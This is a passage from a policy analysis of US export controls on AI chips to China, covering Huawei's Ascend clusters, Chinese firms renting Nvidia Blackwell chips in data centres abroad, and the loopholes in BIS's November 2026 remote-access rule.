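Xu's own comparison with Nvidia shows that Huawei will need more chips to match each Nvidia chip than it did with CloudMatrix, because Nvidia's chips keep improving. He said a full Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 system and 6.7 times the computing power, so matching one Nvidia processor would take about 8.5 Ascends. But Nvidia's figure of 144 counts individual dies, and each package contains two. By package, the ratio is about 17 to one, compared with 3.2 to one for CloudMatrix. The two comparisons use different number formats, so the size of the increase is approximate, but it is too large for the formats alone to explain.

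DeepSeek now uses these chips in its commercial service. It partly designed its V4 model to run on Ascend hardware, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), and on 1 December 2026 it released the software that runs V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950. The company said the system was already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, half received the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek had most of the input tokens stored from earlier requests, which made the short wait for the first token much easier to achieve.

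A broker's report, summarised in 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), compared the Ascend 950DT in this service with an unnamed competing chip. With few users, the Ascend delivered each answer at 94 percent of the competitor's speed. At full load, it processed 33 percent as much input and generated 42 percent as much output. An operator would therefore need about three Ascends to match one competing chip when processing prompts, and about 2.4 when generating answers.

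DeepSeek's statement is about running a model and gives no evidence that the company trained V4.1 Flash on Ascends. Another broker, whose report is covered in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), expects Chinese companies to use Ascends to serve users and Nvidia chips to train new models. Even then, each Ascend that takes over work serving users frees Nvidia capacity for training.

### Supply, energy, failures and software

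Chip supply is the tightest limit, and estimates of it conflict. The House Select Committee on China cites US officials who thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, enough for 24 full-sized Atlas 950s. 中财网's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, double the number a year before, which implies 286,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. The higher figures may include older or simpler chips. Huawei could also have been shipping processors built around its stock of TSMC silicon, which the officials' production estimate might leave out.

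Memory is scarce too. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the US restricted sales, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They also described a way to keep importing it under the exemption for memory packaged with a processor. A company would package the memory with a cheap logic chip and ship it to China, where the buyer would desolder the memory. This looks closer to evasion than avoidance, since processing is hardly the main function of a package designed to be taken apart.

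Huawei says the Ascend 950 uses memory of its own design. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found that only a fraction of the processor dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei sells the rest as weaker versions, pairing slower memory with slower processors. It still had enough Ascend 950DT accelerators to equip a cluster for foreign customers, worth about $150 million, which opened in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

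Energy matters less in China than it would elsewhere. Patel and colleagues argue that the country is short of chips, not electricity, and that since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. Huawei also says new optical components in its 960 supernode save more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as a whole CloudMatrix draws.

Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows, and one fault can halt a training run. 陶 recounts that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, the run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. A run on 6.7 times as many chips of the same reliability would be interrupted about 52 times a day. If each interruption stopped training for ten minutes, the share of time lost would rise from 5 percent to 36 percent. Engineers can reduce the lost time with spare chips and faster recovery, but optical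 links make this harder because they fail more often than copper. Xu claimed that Huawei had made its optical connections 100 times more reliable.

Software has also been an obstacle, since most Chinese companies still write for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and a dozen domestic chipmakers offer incompatible alternatives. DeepSeek has published Ascend versions of many of its own tools, so other developers don't have to repeat all of that work. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, and possibly by 2027.

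A developer that cannot fit enough chips in one place can also spread training over several sites, at some loss of efficiency.

### Limiting the total

A per-chip limit makes a large machine more expensive without capping its size. Capping the size requires a second limit, either on the computing power one user can assemble or on the quantity sellers can supply. BIS has set a volume cap on the H200 but not on the L20 or L2.

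A cap on total TPP removes the advantage of using many small chips. The 10,000 H100s and 66,900 H20s in the earlier example would use the same share of a quota, since each group adds up to about 158 million TPP. But the H20s would have eight times the memory bandwidth, and a cap on TPP alone would again leave bandwidth unrestricted, the omission that made the H20 attractive for running models. Regulators could also limit a site's electricity supply, which is easier to observe from outside. That would penalise inefficient hardware, since a site full of CloudMatrix systems would reach the limit with about 40 percent of the computing power of a site full of NVL72s.

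Quotas are harder to administer than a chip specification because officials have to add up purchases across sellers and work out which buyers are affiliated. Quotas also have no direct effect on chips that China makes for itself. The United States can restrict only the inputs to those chips, mainly chipmaking equipment, memory and access to foreign foundries. The SCALE Act, the bill behind the committee's proposal, would tie export limits to Chinese production, so rising output at Huawei could allow Nvidia to sell more.

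## Renting restricted chips in data centres abroad

Chinese developers that rent chips in data centres abroad can use the same hardware as their American rivals, while those that buy chips made less powerful for export, or link many weaker ones, end up with worse hardware. Until November 2026, a company in Shanghai could lawfully train a model on Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which US rules barred it from buying, as long as someone else owned the processors and they stayed outside China.

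### Why renting was not exporting

US export law governs the movement of goods, software and technical information. BIS (2009) concluded in an advisory opinion that the law does not cover selling computing capacity over the internet, because the provider sends the customer none of these. Export rules would apply only if the provider also supplied something they covered, such as controlled software or an unpublished technical manual.

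The same letter settled two other points that later mattered for AI. Providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. When a foreign customer took home the results of its computation, which today can be a trained model, the provider did not count as the exporter unless it was acting as the customer's agent. The customer could not be the exporter either, because the regulations reserved that term for people in the United States.

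BIS did keep one restriction. Americans need a licence to provide any service, including cloud computing, that they know will directly help certain countries with missiles or anyone with chemical or biological weapons. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. But the request had described providers as unable to see which applications their customers run, and such providers will seldom know that their service is helping with these weapons.

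BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. It was the third BIS opinion on cloud services, according to a lawyer's summary (DeButts, 2014). Each opinion answered one requester on the facts described, and BIS warned in its 2009 letter that different facts might bring different obligations. That letter dealt with customers storing data and running set programs, and it came 13 years before BIS began restricting AI chips. BIS nevertheless kept its position until November 2026, when a new rule narrowed it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

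In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Tan (2026) points out that BIS could restrict foreign clouds by attaching conditions to licences for the American chips they import. But chips bound for Malaysia or Indonesia generally needed no licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have changed that. According to Asia Times, it would have put about 120 countries, including Malaysia, under tighter controls on advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

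### One rental, from purchase to trained model

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal traced the deal, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells it step by step.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Because Aivres is American, the restrictions on Inspur did not stop it from buying the chips. Aivres then sold 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms operator, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304 at roughly $43,000 per chip.

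Aivres had already found Indosat a tenant. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly joined the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract. Only then did Indosat go ahead with the purchase, and by October 2025 the racks were in its Jakarta data centre. (PC Gamer has them delivered to China, which would have been illegal; Tom's Hardware and Tan both place them in Indonesia.)

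Indosat therefore owned the chips, and INF Tech paid to use them. Neither company was on the Entity List, nor was Fudan, and export lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules. If INF Tech had bought the racks for the same building itself, the seller would have needed a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement applies to buyers headquartered in China even when they operate abroad.

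How INF Tech moved its data is not public, but *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes how another company did it. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. The company, unnamed in the article, had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, or some 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be hard to make once they had left.

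The engineers carried the data by plane because sending it over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits a second, 80 terabytes takes 74 days. They returned with several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters, which the same line could carry in less than a day. The finished model is the most valuable item in the exchange and by far the easiest to move. BIS had tried to cover this step in its abandoned *AI Diffusion Rule*, which said that in certain cases a cloud provider should ask whether a customer intended to export a trained model, and then apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

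The company tried to avoid attention. It had first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began auditing end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to use a Malaysian entity, which both thought would attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid making customs officers suspicious. Huang and Lin's account describes no clear breach of US law, but it relies on unnamed people. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025).

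### Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Megaspeed

Datasection, a Japanese company that once sold marketing services, has disclosed unusual detail about its rentals because its shares trade in Tokyo. Its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) announced a three-year, $406 million contract for a data centre in Osaka with 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips, a Blackwell model. That is about $3.09 per chip per hour over the full term. The customer, "one of the world's largest cloud service providers", asked not to be named and dealt through NowNaw Japan, a small Tokyo intermediary.

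The same customer then ordered capacity in Sydney. Datasection's *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025), dated 11 December, lists the hardware there as 10,000 of the newer B300 chips, at a cost of $521 million. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) states that the customer would have a cluster to itself.

Only anonymous sources link Tencent to the deal. The Financial Times cited people familiar with it, whom Wccftech quotes. Barron's cited a person who had learned of the connection in business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection's chief executive would not confirm the connection. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) reports that Tencent said its use of cloud services was transparent and legal.

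Two-thirds of the deal's 15,000 B200 chips were for Australia, according to Datasection's disclosures, though several accounts place them all in Japan. MEXC reported that thousands were already running for Tencent near Osaka in December 2025, but Datasection disclosed that by May 2026 it had acquired only 48 of the 625 B200 servers it had ordered for Osaka, or 384 chips, and intended to use those elsewhere. The customer had asked for a faster connection and better chips, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2026), so Datasection moved the site to Inzai, near Tokyo, and ordered 5,080 B300s for $325 million. It had only begun taking delivery in July 2026 (Datasection 2026).

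Datasection planned to cover more than a quarter of the hardware cost at both sites with the customer's advance payments. If the customer is Tencent, a Chinese company was helping to pay for chips it could not lawfully have bought. Datasection could cancel the contracts if US rules tightened, and its chief executive expected to find a replacement customer after perhaps a week's interruption.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made a much larger deal in Malaysia. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) describes 500 racks with about 36,000 B200 chips, run by Aolani, a local cloud company. Aolani had previously owned about $100 million of hardware. The figures come from press reports, but Nvidia confirmed that it had no objection to the deal and considered it consistent with US rules. Nvidia's confirmation makes the evidence for ByteDance's role stronger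 than the evidence for Tencent's, but it does not establish how many of the racks were running.

Less is known about Alibaba. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that it was training models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* relays a later Bloomberg investigation, based on documents, which found that Alibaba was using chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean company called Megaspeed. Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company under a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned. In November 2026 Alibaba itself warned that the new US rule could affect some of its data-centre plans abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The warning does not confirm which chips Alibaba uses abroad or what it trains on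 them.

Megaspeed may not be one of the lawful cases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025 and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely, and that US officials were examining whether it had also sent chips to China. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites Bloomberg reporting suggesting that Megaspeed's Malaysian sites hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Nvidia has disputed the suspicion.

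No public finding has established where the missing chips are or whether Megaspeed has a Chinese parent. If the chips are in another data centre outside China, Megaspeed was renting out capacity, which was legal. If they are in China, someone smuggled them. If Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, sellers needed a licence to supply it, wherever the chips are now.

| User | Hardware owner | Location | Chips | Hardware or project cost | Basis for naming the user |
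|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat | Jakarta | 2,304 | about $100 million | Newspaper investigation |
| Tencent | Datasection | Inzai and Sydney | 15,080 ordered | $846 million | Anonymous sources; the company's filings give the chips and prices |
| ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | about 36,000 | over $2.5 billion | Press reports; Nvidia had no objection |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed | Malaysia | not public | not public | Documents seen by Bloomberg |
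| Unnamed developer | not public | Malaysia | about 300 servers | not public | Unnamed people involved |

These are unlikely to be the only cases. Tan cites at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. The Information found that Google and Microsoft were also offering Chinese companies Nvidia servers in data centres outside China.

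### Renting inside the United States

A Chinese company could also rent chips in Virginia or Texas. The 2009 opinion applied there as it did abroad, and BIS had even less control over the hardware, because a chip that Nvidia sells to an American data centre never leaves the country and so needs no export licence. Tan notes that the same is true if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign parent.

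Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips in American data centres but found very little information about such rentals. One likely reason is that these companies prefer other countries, because the US government has more legal and practical power to gather intelligence within its own borders. Another is that a domestic rental leaves few public traces. C4ADS found Megaspeed's imports in trade data, and Datasection had to inform its shareholders, but moving a rack from an American warehouse to an American data centre creates no import record. The provider had no duty under export law to ask where its customer came from, and cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

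The scarcity of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how much renting goes on, or to what would happen after a ban on foreign rentals alone. Tan expects such a ban would encourage Chinese companies to try American data centres instead. The House Select Committee on China wants BIS to cover both foreign and American data centres, by restricting what US persons may provide for clouds in the United States and how exported chips may be used for clouds elsewhere. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over both.

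### The arguments over closing the gap

The simplest argument for closing this gap is that the United States forbids the sale of certain chips to China because of what they can compute, and a renter gets the same computation. Rented chips don't suit some uses, such as weapons that must carry their own processors, but Tan considers them more than sufficient for training frontier models and analysing intelligence. Supporters of controls also argue that Chinese developers can use American hardware to catch up with the American companies that paid to develop the leading models. They expect closing the gap to make licensed exports a better bargaining tool, because an offer of H200s is worth less to a company that can already rent Blackwells, which are a generation ahead.

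Nvidia argues that Chinese demand helps keep the world's data centres on American technology, and has said that the rules permit foreign clouds "by design". Tan reports that Southeast Asia's data-centre market should exceed $30 billion by 2030, and that Chinese customers are reserving much of the capacity for five to seven years. Operators that lose those customers, or no longer want to vet them for Washington, could turn to Chinese chips, but would currently struggle to get enough. Huawei's first export cluster was worth about $150 million, compared with more than $2.5 billion for the Aolani project alone.

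The intelligence argument is weaker for providers that are not American, such as Indosat, Datasection, Aolani and Megaspeed. US law allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that rents from one may reveal what it is working on. If Tan is right that Chinese companies avoid American data centres because they fear surveillance, the customers of most interest to US intelligence are also the most likely to rent elsewhere.

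The case for holding the restriction in reserve is stronger. Washington can surprise Beijing with it only once, and using it gives China another reason to build its own chips. China can also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. But Chinese companies will keep every model they train while Washington waits, and the threat will weaken as China's own chips improve.

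Tan also questions whether any single renter has enough chips to matter, and says INF Tech's 2,300 are orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. That seems too dismissive, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are much slower than INF Tech's chips. At 40 percent utilisation, INF Tech's 32 racks could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 50 days. ByteDance's 500 racks could reach California's threshold of 10^26 in about 32 days, which is enough computing power to train a very large model.

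Host countries have the most direct objection, since they would lose business under a rule they had no part in making. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the November rule to reduce demand at existing and planned data centres across the region (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Some operators are badly exposed. DayOne, a Singaporean company with large sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, earned 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. DayOne had obtained about $3.67 billion in further financing for Johor the month before the rule appeared (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*).

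A government that wants to control rentals has to identify the renter, but customers can work through shell companies, hide their location and divide a training run among several data centres. Most of the checking would fall to cloud providers, because BIS already struggles to police hardware. Tan suggests starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing other renters only above a certain amount of computing power. That would spare ordinary customers, but other renters could avoid audits by staying below the threshold.

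### Kimi K3 and the review of August 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose benchmark results came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, according to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, but BIS's enforcement arm began a review a few days later.

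Its staff set out to compile two lists, one of countries through which smugglers moved restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used such chips remotely, which was legal at the time. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved draft rules that would have addressed part of the problem, including limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

The accusation does not support The Next Web's view that Kimi K3 proves Chinese companies could reach Blackwell chips by wholly legal means. The official alleged both smuggling, which is a crime, and remote use, which was not, and did not say publicly how much either contributed to the model. Kimi K3's influence was political, because a strong Chinese model made the gap in the rules look urgent to officials who had known about it for years.

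Nvidia began limiting its overseas cloud partners' rentals to Chinese firms before BIS published its rule on remote access on 16 November. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company was holding these partners to a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. A provider like Aolani, with $100 million of earlier hardware and $2.5 billion for ByteDance, would miss that quota by a wide margin if Nvidia measured it by the value of the equipment. Chinese cloud companies and developers were meanwhile trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rules changed. Within ten days of the rule's publication, sellers of Nvidia chips had told smaller cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

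## The November 2026 rule on remote access and the limits of its wording

The November 2026 rule allows cloud companies to have Chinese tenants but requires a licence above a certain amount of computing power. A Chinese company can still rent about 300 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors without a licence, yet the rule led Nvidia's sellers to turn away cloud companies with Chinese tenants. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and the wording may still change.

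### When a supplier needs a licence

BIS still regulates shipments of chips and did not declare that renting out computing power is an export, but whether a shipment needs a licence now depends on who will use the chips remotely. A supplier needs one if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Because the test is where the customer is headquartered, the rule applies to data centres in Japan as much as in China, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries. BIS has used the same headquarters test for direct sales of chips since November 2023, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License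 Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Awareness of a high probability again counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer knowledge when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects suppliers to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. In the Jakarta deal, Aivres had lined up INF Tech as a tenant before it sold the racks to Indosat, so Aivres would clearly have had knowledge. An operator that buys chips first and looks for tenants later is a harder case, because Morrison Foerster interprets the rule as covering what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction.

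BIS added a clause on changes of use to cover that situation. If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase. The export regulations already treated a change in an item's use within one foreign country as a kind of transfer, so BIS did not need a new category.

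The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so renting through a broker, as Datasection's customer did, does not avoid it. It also covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, which probably includes power that a foreign contractor uses to train a model for a Chinese client. BIS withdrew the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content, which might otherwise have applied to a server assembled abroad around controlled chips.

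In the same rule, BIS removed most of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including its special export classification for model weights, the parameters a developer keeps after training. The new control therefore depends entirely on access to the hardware.

### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so a customer can use 758 of them without crossing the threshold. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack performs 180 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 2,500 trillion for each of its 72 processors. Each processor therefore has a TPP of 2,500 × 16 = 40,000, and a customer can use 300 of them without a licence. That is equivalent to 150 of the two-processor modules that Nvidia also calls GB200. A customer renting full racks can rent four before needing a licence.

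| Cluster | Total TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Four GB200 racks, 288 processors | 11.5 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3, 2,048 H800s | 32.4 | 2.7 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta, 2,304 processors | 92.2 | 7.7 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, if its 500 racks match INF Tech's | 1,440 | 120 |

BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The threshold is low enough to do this for frontier training. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second, so it would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

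Developers can do a lot with less than that. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, which 758 H800s could supply in about five months. The threshold also limits capacity at any one time, not total use, so a customer may run its four racks for years.

The allowance is even more generous for running models. 758 H800s would produce 1.4 million tokens a second, or about 120 billion a day, at the 1,850 tokens a second that DeepSeek reported for each chip. Because TPP doesn't measure memory, a customer can also get 43 percent more memory bandwidth within the same allowance by choosing H200s over H100s.

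The rule does not cover chips that fall below the ordinary export limits. Morrison Foerster says it controls items in the existing export categories for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and Nvidia's L20 is in neither category. A Chinese company could rent any number of L20s abroad, though it can also buy them at home.

### Splitting a rental

BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers" as well as by building, to keep customers from avoiding the rule by renting four racks in each of several buildings and connecting them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".

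Suppose a Shanghai developer rents three GB200 racks in Malaysia and three in Japan from the same operator, which has connected the two sites by a private network and moves jobs between them. Each site provides 8.6 million TPP and together they provide 17.3 million, so the operator's supplier needs a licence. The wording therefore covers the arrangement the clause was meant to stop.

Looser connections are harder to classify. Almost every data centre is on the internet, so a connection alone cannot be enough, but "a unified whole" is not a technical test. An operator might share capacity and balance workloads between two sites without replicating data, and argue that this meets only part of the description. Another might run its sites separately while a customer's own software synchronises a training run across them. The sites would then work as one machine, but the operator would not have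 built it and might not know about it, and a supplier needs a licence only if it has knowledge.

The description also depends on how the sites are connected, not on who owns them. An operator with ten unconnected sites could apparently give the same Chinese customer four racks at each, for a total of 2,880 processors, more than INF Tech rented in Jakarta. Morrison Foerster already suggests that companies with several sites check whether BIS might count the sites together, and consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

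Suppose the developer rents three racks from each of five unrelated operators in five countries. The developer would have 1,080 processors and 43.2 million TPP, 3.6 times the threshold, but no data centre would exceed the threshold and none would be linked to another. On Morrison Foerster's account of the wording, none of the five rentals would trigger the remote-access requirement, even if every operator knew about the other four.

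How useful this would be depends on the work. A single training run spread over five countries would lose much of its time waiting for data, and if the customer connected the sites itself, the same doubt would arise about who has to do the linking. But each site could serve users, run experiments or generate answers for reinforcement learning on its own with little loss. To close this loophole, BIS would have to count each customer's rentals worldwide, and an operator has no reliable way to learn what its competitors have rented out.

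Suppose a Chinese company has subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and the Cayman Islands, and each rents two racks in the same building. Each subsidiary has 5.8 million TPP, and together they have 17.3 million. The rule covers all three, wherever they are registered, because their ultimate parent is in China, but it is less certain whether the operator must add their racks together.

BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one passage to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in a listed country and in others to "companies". If the threshold applies to companies collectively, an operator has to add up everything it provides to Chinese customers, so three unrelated start-ups with two racks each would together exceed it. If it applies to each entity separately, a parent could try to claim a separate allowance for every subsidiary. That claim looks weak, because computing power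 sold to subsidiaries is easily described as being "for" their parent. It is less clear whether unrelated customers must be counted together, a common question for any operator with several small Chinese tenants.

### Recommender systems

The remote-access requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS gives those used by online retailers and social media companies as examples and reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

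Two of the largest known Chinese renters are in these businesses. Alibaba runs online shops, and ByteDance's TikTok depends on recommendations. If ByteDance used its Malaysian racks only to choose videos, the remote-access requirement would not apply. The same racks can also train a language model with new software but no new hardware. Switching to training would count as a change of use and require a licence, but an operator that does not monitor its customers' work would not notice the switch.

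Mixed use is also a problem. A customer with 20 racks might use 16 for recommendations and four for training language models. If only the four count, the customer stays below the threshold, so it has an incentive to describe as much of its work as possible as recommendation. An operator could ask for a written assurance but would need technical access to verify it. Even then, the two uses might be hard to tell apart, because companies increasingly build recommenders from the same kind of neural network as language models.

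### Five countries and American companies

BIS added a separate licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold and applies whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. It covers the case of the five unrelated operators better than the remote-access clause does, since any of them in these countries would need a licence for its chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Japan and Australia, where Datasection was building, are not on the list.

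Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the country requirement. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that they must file monthly reports in return. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover remote access, so the requirement would apply if Microsoft's Malaysian site gave a Chinese customer remote access to more than 12,000,000 TPP.

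BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. It did not define how much tolerance would trigger these measures. Malaysia and Singapore would have to weigh that threat against the business Chinese tenants bring.

Neither requirement covers data centres inside the United States, because their chips are never exported and BIS describes the remote-access control as applying to "overseas data centers". INF Tech could therefore rent its 32 racks in Virginia without triggering the rule. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would do little to restrict such rentals. It would allow American cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

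### The argument over authority

The case that BIS needed a new law starts from its own advisory opinions, which held that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, made a similar argument to Congress for his Remote Access Security Act, saying that physical export controls do not apply when China reaches American technology through the cloud. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It had not become law when BIS issued its rule ten months later, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported only that it had passed the House. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

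BIS avoided much of this objection by regulating the chip rather than the rental. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* does not treat the rule as a complete reversal of the earlier position. BIS has long required licences for otherwise uncontrolled goods when the exporter knows they will help build missiles or chemical weapons, and a control based on remote use works in the same way. BIS had also attached conditions on remote use to individual licences before the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that, under the January 2026 policy for the H200, exporters must confirm that no prohibited user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale.

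BIS therefore has a strong legal basis for applying the rule to new shipments, but a weaker one for applying it to chips that a foreign company already owns and keeps in the same building, since only their use changes. A company would find it difficult to contest the rule in either case. Johnson notes that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment. The same act exempts export rules from the statute under which companies normally challenge federal regulations, so a challenger would have to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

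The Remote Access Security Act would make that argument much harder to make. It would also let BIS restrict rentals inside the United States, which chip export controls cannot do.

### Existing rentals

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". This is a surprisingly mild penalty for an unlicensed activity. BIS probably has few other grounds for a penalty, since the chips arrived before the rule existed and their use has not changed. An operator that plans to expand with Nvidia's next processors needs to keep its supply, but one that already has all the hardware it needs might finish its Chinese contracts and accept the restrictions.

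Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Wiley's alert states that, before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing this remote access. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", noting that chips for companies headquartered in China already needed a licence.

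Operators have money at stake in this disagreement. If the earlier rentals were lawful, BIS has imposed a new burden on contracts companies signed in good faith, sometimes with their lawyers' approval. If BIS regards some of those rentals as violations, operators that apply for a licence by February may be giving the agency evidence against themselves. The legality of the earlier rentals also determines whether deals like INF Tech's were avoidance, as export lawyers believed at the time, or evasion.

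### Who wrote the rule, and the first reactions

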